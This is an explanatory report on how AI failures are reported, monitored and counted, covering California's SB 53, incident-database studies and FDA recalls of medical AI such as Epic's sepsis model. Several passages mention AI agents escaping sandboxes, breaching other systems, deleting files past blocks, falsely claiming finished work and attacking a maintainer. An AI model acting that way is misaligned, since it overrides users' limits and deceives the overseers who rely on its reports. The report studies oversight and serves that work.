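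This shows that a large number of reports is manageable, but not that reports alone improve safety. Stein and Dunlop (2024) write in *Safe beyond sale* that incident reporting in health care works best together with standardised corrective actions, and that transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. An AI authority would likewise need staff who understand the reports and some power to make developers act on them. The analogy with pilots is imperfect, because an AI company has more to lose commercially from admitting a failure and can employ lawyers to decide that an event does not have to be reported.

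A law could reduce the number of reports by treating near misses differently according to how far they got. An agent that escapes its containment, or reaches someone else's system without permission, would require an individual report within days. Blocked attempts would be reported as a monthly count, together with the number of sessions. In the example, the authority would receive a count of 3,000 attempts in 30 million sessions. If the count rose to 15,000 the next month, the authority could ask why without having read any individual cases. The counts would need to be broken down by severity, because a steady total can hide a rise in serious attempts, as happened in one of OpenAI's training runs.

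A law can also define incidents broadly but cover only a narrow set of companies. Matias and Zhang (2026) object to this narrow coverage in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They cite University of Toronto researchers who demonstrated in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below its computing threshold, and the developer of a downloaded model may never learn what it did. Reports about such models would have to come from victims, security researchers and the companies that run the agents.

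### Confidential or public reports

California has good reasons to keep incident reports confidential. A description of how an agent escaped may help an attacker exploit the weakness before the developer fixes it, and companies write more frankly when they don't expect their reports to be made public. Confidentiality probably helps the state learn more about incidents, but it limits what everyone else can learn from them.

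In July 2026, OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its logs. If OpenAI had instead sent California a confidential report, SB 53 would have let officials forward it to other parts of government, but the law does not list other developers among the recipients. Anthropic might have had to wait for the annual summary, which goes to the legislature and the governor and leaves out the names and details of individual cases.

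An authority could avoid much of this by promptly sending developers a technical warning that omits the company's name. Anthropic would have known what to look for from a message such as "agents have used a package service to reach the internet from an isolated test," and an attacker would have learned little from it once the flaw was fixed. A fuller report could become public later. Victims would still need a separate notice immediately.

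Publication also lets outsiders check whether the law is working. California's first summary will cover a year in which AI agents broke into several organisations. If the Office of Emergency Services applies the threshold as Snow did, the summary could omit all of those breaches and still be accurate.

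## Who notices AI failures: a study of 480 public incidents

Governments keep most of the incident reports they receive confidential, so researchers studying how AI failures are discovered usually rely on public databases. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which draws mainly on news reports. Internal monitoring detected the failure in 24 incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases brought the other 456 to light.

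A failure that a company catches and fixes itself rarely reaches the news, so the database includes few cases where monitoring worked. The result above may therefore make monitoring look worse than it is.

### How 1,365 records became 480

Mumtaz and colleagues started with all 1,365 records then in the database and kept only incidents from 2020 to 2026. They used an automated text search and a manual review to narrow these to 1,123 that concerned the governance of systems after deployment. Excluding malicious misuse and pure misinformation left 568. Two more rounds of review removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance.

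Excluding misuse and misinformation removed about half of the remaining records and could have raised or lowered the 5%. Developers find a good deal of misuse through their own monitoring, such as the espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code, so leaving out such cases may make monitoring look weaker. But the people who report a scam are often its victims. Mumtaz and colleagues do not say who detected the cases they excluded.

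The study also estimated how well organisations had met their duties after deployment. A program searched the news reports and the database's fields for evidence on nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For example, words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that the organisation had withdrawn the system. By this measure, 57.5% of the incidents led to a recall, suspension or removal, usually after public harm.

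Keyword coding is a crude way to judge compliance. A news story about a chatbot's bad advice seldom mentions whether the company had a monitoring plan, and a reporter may write "shutdown" because a critic demanded one. The program could label a case as having insufficient evidence, but it rated 77.1% of the incidents non-compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, which did not yet apply to high-risk systems. Mumtaz and colleagues stress that their codes are not legal judgments, and they leave comparison with experts' assessments to future work.

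### What the 5% can support

Let m be the share of noticed failures that internal monitoring catches first. Let a be the chance that such a failure enters the public database, and b the same chance for a failure that outsiders notice first. The share of internally detected cases in the database is then

ma / (ma + (1 − m)b).

If this share is 5%, then m / (1 − m) = (1/19) × (b/a). The answer depends entirely on b/a, which nobody has measured:

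| How much likelier an outsider's discovery is to enter the database (b/a) | Share of noticed failures that monitoring catches first (m) |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 5% |
| 19 times | 50% |
| 171 times | 90% |

A ratio well above 1 is plausible, because a company has little reason to publicise a fault that it fixed before anyone complained. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably under-records such cases. The 5% therefore indicates that the public almost always learns of AI failures through outsiders, but it does not measure how many failures monitoring catches.

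Some cases are also hard to classify as either internal or external detection. In July 2026 Hugging Face's monitoring caught OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic found its own models' breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

### A compliance gap that is partly built in

Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents fully or partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the others, and call this contrast their most consequential finding. But the program used the detection method, together with monitoring keywords, to code compliance with that duty, so incidents found by internal monitoring began with evidence of compliance that the others lacked.

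The percentages correspond to 21 of 24 incidents and 24 of 456. Together these are 45 incidents, or 9.4% of the sample. The study found continuous monitoring under the NIST framework in the same share of incidents, which suggests that the two ratings rest on much the same evidence. A significance test gave p < 0.001, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out a link created by how the study coded the incidents.

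Some of the gap may still be real. Under the full NIST framework, which also covers responses to harm and disclosure, 95.8% of the internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, against 58.1% of the rest. Organisations that monitor their systems may well be better run in other ways, as Mumtaz and colleagues note, and they warn against reading the result as a causal effect. They still use the 24 incidents to suggest that compliance with the AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85% if organisations monitored their systems, a projection that largely repeats the coding rule.

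### What a company's own records contain

A company's internal records include failures that never become public. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed Microsoft's incident tickets from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

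The 38.3% is not directly comparable to the 95% that outsiders found in the AIID sample, because the "people" in the Microsoft study include the company's own engineers as well as its customers. If an engineer noticed a fault before any alarm went off, the ticket counted as a human report, even though the company had found the problem itself.

The failures were also different. Most of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely were problems with running the service, rather than harmful responses such as a chatbot encouraging a delusion. Slow or degraded service accounted for 49.8% and failed deployments for 35.7%. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned.

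Monitors work well for outages because a failed request leaves an error that software can count. One of Microsoft's monitors, for example, raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. A harmful or nonsensical answer can arrive on time and without an error code, and Chen and colleagues note that users often report such cases. People may therefore detect an even larger share of the failures that matter for safety, though the study does not give separate figures for each type of failure.

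The monitors were also immature. Nearly 46% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other services. About 11% of the incidents the monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of the incidents that people reported. Microsoft has had time to improve the monitors since the data ended in early 2024.

Automatic alarms reached the right team on the first attempt 90.7% of the time, whereas staff had to reassign 14.3% of the incidents that people reported. Engineers also resolved monitor-reported incidents faster, partly because the alarms often came with diagnostic data and a troubleshooting guide. Some of the difference may be because monitors find the more familiar faults.

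Microsoft's tickets better show how a company finds its failures than a news database does, but even they omit any failure that neither a monitor nor a person noticed. Neither study can therefore show how often monitoring misses failures.

### Six filters before a failure becomes public

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. An incident might be, for example, an energy company's chatbot wrongly telling 2,000 customers that they do not qualify for a discount.

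1. **Detection.** Most of the customers believe the chatbot and pay the full price. A hundred later learn that they qualified.
2. **Attribution.** Seventy of them blame confusing rules or their own mistake. Thirty realise that the chatbot was wrong.
3. **Recording.** Ten of the thirty saved the conversation.
4. **Disclosure.** Nine of these complain to the company, which refunds them and corrects the chatbot. One tells a local newspaper.
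5. **Capture.** The newspaper's story has to reach the database, which is less likely if it is not in English.
6. **Scope.** An editor or a classifier has to decide that a lost discount fits the database's definition of harm.

If the story is accepted, 2,000 wrong answers become one record. If the company's own monitor had caught the fault after 20 answers, there would probably be no record. Sidhu and colleagues say the field's unsolved problems include how to count repeated failures and harm spread over many people.

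Small differences at each filter multiply. If a subtle failure has a 50% chance of passing each filter, it has a 1.6% chance of passing all six (0.5^6). A dramatic failure with a 90% chance of passing each has a 53% chance of passing all six (0.9^6), so it is about 34 times as likely to enter the database. A shocking reply in English that spreads on social media passes easily, while a credit model that subtly penalises certain postcodes may never appear.

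The database's methods also affect the count. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AIID held 1,460 incidents. Its editors rely on submissions, and 123 named contributors had supplied about 84% of them. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly lead to one. It uses language models to sort clusters of news articles and may record the same event again if another article appears more than four days later.

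Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases in 2025 linking American chatbots to self-harm and got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. The monitor's larger total therefore does not mean that it has found six times as many failures.

### Why a count is not a failure rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

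reports = uses × failures per use × chance that a failure is reported.

If reports of failures double, the system may have become more dangerous, more popular or more newsworthy. To find the failure rate, an analyst needs the number of uses and a rough estimate of how many failures go unreported.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with AI in 2024, and 12 million in 2025, in which they sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The number in which the AI encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose by a factor of about 1.7, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching records in the AIID rose from 2 to 12. Judged by those records alone, chatbots would have seemed to be getting much worse.

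These rough estimates extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. The 60% is probably too high for ordinary conversations, because OpenAI measured bad responses on "challenging" ones. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 58.6% probability that use was growing while the rate fell. The estimate was possible only because OpenAI had published how many of its users have such conversations.

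A news-based count of incidents may reveal little, as a comparison with compulsory reports shows. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the AIID never recorded more than 4 incidents. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123).

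Some disagreement was inevitable, because the AIID also includes driver-assistance systems and cars outside California, while the state's reports include collisions too minor to make the news. But the AIID was also slow, with an average reporting delay of 170 days in the self-driving data, far too long to help anyone stop a failure in progress.

California also collects the number of miles driven, which let Abraham and colleagues calculate AIID incidents per million miles. The rate appeared to fall, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so even with mileage data they could not tell whether the cars had become safer.

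A company that tests on busy city streets may have more collisions per mile than one that keeps to quiet suburbs, even if its cars are better. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* notes that Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers over 7.14 million miles because it had access to its own mileage, and that public incident data could not have supported this comparison. The company with the best data thus has an interest in the result, as would an AI developer that published its own failure rates.

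### Searching public posts for misbehaving agents

Researchers can avoid some of the filters by looking for failures themselves instead of waiting for journalists to report them. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts in which users shared screenshots or transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or users did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions or getting around a restriction.

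The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A fast language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents. The AIID had recorded only a small fraction of them.

In the highest-scoring incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In other cases, agents deleted files after a block should have stopped them, or claimed to have finished work they had not done. Most of the harm was limited or easy to repair, so these reports are useful in much the same way as near-miss reports.

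The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so growing discussion of the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. But several new agents came out during those months, and the researchers do not know how many people were using them. The increase could reflect more use, better evidence in the posts or worse behaviour.

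The count of 698 is also less certain than it looks. About three quarters of the incidents received a 5, a score that allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. To test the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the model's scores with those of two human experts on 52 posts. The model's scores matched the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts' scores matched each other, but 52 posts are too few to rule out a small rate of false alarms. If the model wrongly gave a passing score to 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, there would be about 367 false reports, or 41% of the 895.

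Even a genuine transcript may show a mistake rather than a hidden goal. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood. Because the folder is lost either way, the distinction may matter less for deciding how to supervise agents than for a theory of scheming.

The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on a developer's permission or a journalist's interest. It could in principle detect a failure within minutes of a post, but it misses failures that nobody posts about on X. Programmers are likely to post about a coding agent, while a company's staff may be bound by confidentiality and people who use AI for housing or benefits may not post at all.

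### Protected reports from outside researchers

Searches of public posts find failures that users happen to encounter. Outside researchers can look for flaws deliberately, before anyone is hurt, but a developer's terms of service may forbid the necessary tests. A researcher who probes a model for dangerous behaviour can then lose their account or face a legal threat.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy modelled on how software companies handle reports of security weaknesses. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, not only security faults, and would promise not to punish good-faith research. A shared system would send each report to every company the flaw might affect, since a prompt that defeats one model's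 safeguards may work on others.

The promise of protection would be hard to apply in cybersecurity and biology, where a researcher's tests can look exactly like misuse. A monitor might ban the researcher's account before anyone read the report. Developers could reduce this risk by registering researchers in advance, but that would exclude people who come across a flaw by accident, so developers would also need to let users appeal bans.

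Like a news story, a flaw report does not give a failure rate, because researchers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. But a developer can use the report to search its own logs, which contain both the failures and the total number of uses, and work out how often the flaw occurred and whom it harmed. This would not help with a model whose weights are public, because the developer has no logs of its use. Outsiders also cannot report flaws in a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the long-running model that escaped its sandbox.

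## Medical AI: device clearance, field reports and recalls

Chatbot developers mostly decide for themselves what to test, and outsiders learn of failures largely from news stories and users' posts. Medical device makers in the United States work under a stricter system. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether they may sell a device, the law requires them to report certain failures, and they recall faulty products. Modern device regulation began in 1976, so medical AI entered a system with decades of practice.

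### From clearance to recall

A new device can reach the American market by three main routes. Devices that could seriously injure patients usually need premarket approval, which demands the most evidence. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Most AI devices take the third route, called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Of the 691 AI devices examined in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), 668 had come through 510(k).

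This route does not require a manufacturer to test the device prospectively, on patients followed from the start of the study. The older device may not have had rigorous clinical testing either, so gaps in the evidence can carry over from one device to the next. By 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. An earlier review, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that only half of the devices had a reported clinical performance study, and that 2% of those studies were randomised trials.

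The studies are also fairly small. Lin and colleagues found a median sample size of 300 where manufacturers reported one. By the rule of three, a fault that never appeared among 300 patients could still affect up to 1% of patients. FDA clearance is a formal release decision by an outside body, but it often rests on limited evidence.

After clearance, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. They must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or 5 days if the manufacturer has to act quickly to protect public health, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The malfunction rule covers some near misses, which California's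 frontier AI law mostly leaves out.

In a recall, the manufacturer removes the device or corrects it where it is, for example with a software update or new instructions. Most recalls are voluntary. A recall can protect future patients but comes too late for those whose diagnoses the device has already missed.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-studied failure in medical AI involved a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of American patients, sold the model without FDA clearance, so the case is evidence about a developer's own validation but not about the regulator's decisions.

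Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The company developed it using more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model calculates a risk score several times an hour for every patient in the hospital. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

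Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, checked the model on their own patients and published the results in 2021. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model

- raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total
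- caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67%
- was right in 843 of its 6,971 alerts, or about 12%.

The two results differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

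Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning each hospital should do. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic also pointed out that the model would have flagged 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The threshold objection is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the AUC would have stayed at 0.63 because it covers all thresholds. Flagging the 183 patients is a real benefit, although staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 stays to find each one (6,971 / 183).

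In a second Michigan study, of 77,000 patients, the model's AUC depended heavily on when the scores were recorded. It was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before the first order for a blood culture. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024), the researchers suspected that the model was picking up signs that doctors already thought the patient might have sepsis. Such a model can score well in a test and still give doctors little new information.

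As in the A/B test that misled OpenAI in April 2025, the evaluation shared a flaw with the training. Epic could probably have found the problem before release, without years of field reports, by checking only the scores from before doctors acted. The case therefore partly supports a better release evaluation.

Even a better evaluation would not have shown how well the model would perform at every hospital. Across external validations, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker.

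### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 and let hospitals adjust it to their own historical data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The team included Singh and the 2021 study's lead author, so the improvement they found is fairly credible.

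| Version and evaluation | Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First version, Epic's own figures | Up to the time clinicians intervened | 0.76–0.83 |
| First version, Michigan, 2021 | Before clinicians intervened | 0.63 |
| First version, Michigan, 2024 | Before a blood culture order | 0.53 |
| First version, four systems, 2026 | Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second version, four systems, 2026 | Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82–0.92 |
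| Second version, four systems, 2026 | Before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80–0.90 |

This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found. But Wong and colleagues found problems that a high AUC doesn't rule out. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or receive far too many alerts. Even with the right local threshold, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

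The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic says the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches about 42% of the total.

The model can also influence the data used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a clinician to order them. They acknowledge that this could inflate the measured accuracy. The rate of sepsis diagnoses did not change when the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

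Correction was slow. The first large outside validation appeared about three years after the model's release, although it used data from 2018 and 2019. According to Wong and colleagues, all four health systems used the first version for live alerts until they switched to the second. Michigan switched around November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their criticism. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic update in five days because it controlled the only copy in use, whereas Epic's customers had to install the replacement themselves.

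### What recalls reveal about clearance

Recalls are a rough measure of what goes wrong with devices after the FDA clears them. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices.

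That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because 96.6% of the devices got through their first year without a recall. Many of the devices were also new, and a device cleared a year before the study ended could only have had an early recall. The slow repairs may be more worrying, since 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved at the end of the study, 20 of them after more than three years.

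Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This suggests that more testing before clearance would prevent some recalls. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives weaker support. It followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation. In the raw figures, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had been recalled, against 2.6% of those with one.

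That difference shrank considerably when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device features. Devices whose documents did not make clear whether there had been a clinical study had 1.39 times the risk of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues call missing information one of the most significant factors, but they used a lenient standard, counting a factor as raising the risk if the probability that it did so was at least 80%. The two studies also cover largely the same devices, so they are not independent evidence.

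Hardware had a much clearer effect. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of software-only products. Lin and colleagues list low battery life, a cracked probe handle and a faulty locking mechanism among the reasons for recalls. Most recalls in their sample did involve software, but often because of ordinary bugs, such as flipped images or another patient's scan appearing in a comparison. They list low sensitivity as the example reason for only one of the 40 recalled devices.

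A recall shows that someone found a fault, but it takes case-by-case judgment to tell whether a test before clearance could have found it. A tester might well catch a flipped image, but a part that wears out after two years is much harder to anticipate. A device with no recalls may be safe, little used or poorly monitored. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but the companies' products may simply have more users to notice faults.

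### Thin reports from the field

The reports that manufacturers must file go into a public FDA database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to only 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, which is hard to reconcile with their table, where the four largest product categories add up to 82%. On either figure, the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices.

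The two products are not necessarily worse than the rest, because, as Babic and colleagues point out, the products' makers may be unusually diligent about reporting. The database also doesn't record how often each device is used, so an analyst cannot calculate a failure rate. Public databases of AI incidents have the same limitation.

The 943 reports also lack basic facts. None gives the location of the event, 32% have no date, and 73% do not state whether the person reporting was a health professional. Such information is missing more often than in reports on other devices. The categories can also mislead. The database lists two deaths, but both reports state that the device was not the cause.

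Recalls often happen without any such report. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching entry in MAUDE or in the European safety notices the researchers searched. The search may have missed some entries because names differed, but manufacturers probably found many of these faults through their own testing or complaints that never reached a public database. Some of the reports that did exist may have been filed after the recall.

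### Why drift produces no malfunction report

MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. These categories suit a pump that stops but fit drift poorly. Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions become less like the data a model learned from. Babic and colleagues divide it into covariate shift, in which the patients change, and concept drift, in which the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes. Concept drift can happen, for example, when doctors start ordering a test for everyone that they once ordered only for the very sick.

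Suppose that a device detects a disease in 90% of younger patients who have it and in 60% of older ones. When the FDA clears the device, 90% of the patients with the disease are young. The device then detects

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87% of cases.

Three years later, half of the patients with the disease are old, and the device detects

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%.

For every 1,000 patients with the disease, the device now misses 250 instead of 130. The software has not changed, and nothing has broken. Each missed case looks like the misses expected at clearance, so no single doctor has an obvious event to report.

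A hospital can detect the change if it compares the device's results with later diagnoses and has enough cases. With 100 cases a month, the expected number of misses rises from 13 to 25, and chance would rarely produce a jump that large. A hospital with 10 cases a month would go from about 1 miss to 2 or 3, which could easily happen by chance. It would need to collect results for many months or pool them with other hospitals' results.

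Staff can also monitor the device's input data. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for safety checks on AI in radiology, recommends monitoring both inputs and outputs for shifts, and testing each model on local data before a hospital uses it. In the example, an input monitor could detect the growing share of older patients long before anyone confirmed the missed diagnoses. It would be less useful against concept drift, because the patients might look the same as before while the meaning of their data had changed.

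### Approving updates in advance

The natural remedy for drift is to retrain the model, but a significant change may require a new FDA submission. This requirement protects patients from untested updates, but it also discourages manufacturers from updating an ageing model. As a compromise, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes which changes it wants to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

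For the device above, a plan might allow retraining every six months on data from recent patients. The manufacturer could release a new version only if, on a fresh test set, it detected at least 85% of all cases and at least 75% of cases among older patients, without raising more false alarms than the current version. Extending the device to children would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

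If such a plan allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could reduce detection from 87% to 77% without breaking a rule. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the version the FDA originally cleared, prevents this. OpenAI's practice of comparing each ChatGPT update with the previous one has the same weakness.

*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, published in February 2026, describes the FDA's 2024 guidance on these plans as final and its broader 2025 guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life as a draft. Manufacturers can therefore use the plans, but evidence that the plans make devices safer is still missing. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues compared devices with and without a plan. Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved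 radiology AI devices had received new software versions.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

Medical review is easier because a device has a defined use. An evaluator can check whether a sepsis model ranks patients correctly before doctors act, because the patients' records eventually show who developed sepsis, even if experts disagree about its exact definition. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) notes that traditional methods work well for a model with a single task but not for one with hundreds or thousands. Most of the paper's authors work for Google, which sells such models, but the point is hard to dispute. When someone asks a chatbot for advice about a marriage or a business, the developer rarely learns what happened next, and there may be no agreed measure of a good result.

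The 510(k) comparison with an older product would also work poorly for general-purpose AI models. It depends on the new product doing much the same thing as the old one, but a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Those abilities most need a strong release evaluation.

Other parts of the system would transfer more easily. A developer could report malfunctions that would probably cause serious harm if they happened again, along with the number of uses, which MAUDE lacks. It could also agree in advance which changes to a model or its system prompt need only a short set of tests and which need a full evaluation. Companies that build products on a model could test it on their own users' tasks, as hospitals should with a sepsis model. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues add that complaints and reports of serious events are unlikely to be enough for generative AI, so developers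 also need to actively look for problems.

Recalls would not work for AI models with published weights, because the developer may not know who downloaded them. A medical device manufacturer can usually find the hospitals that bought its product.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue time-limited clearances, which would lapse unless the manufacturer supplied confirming evidence from real use. The same rule for a hosted AI model would require its developer to collect that evidence and give the release decision an end date, which it often lacks now. This rule would suit faults that build up slowly or affect a small share of users, but not catastrophic ones.
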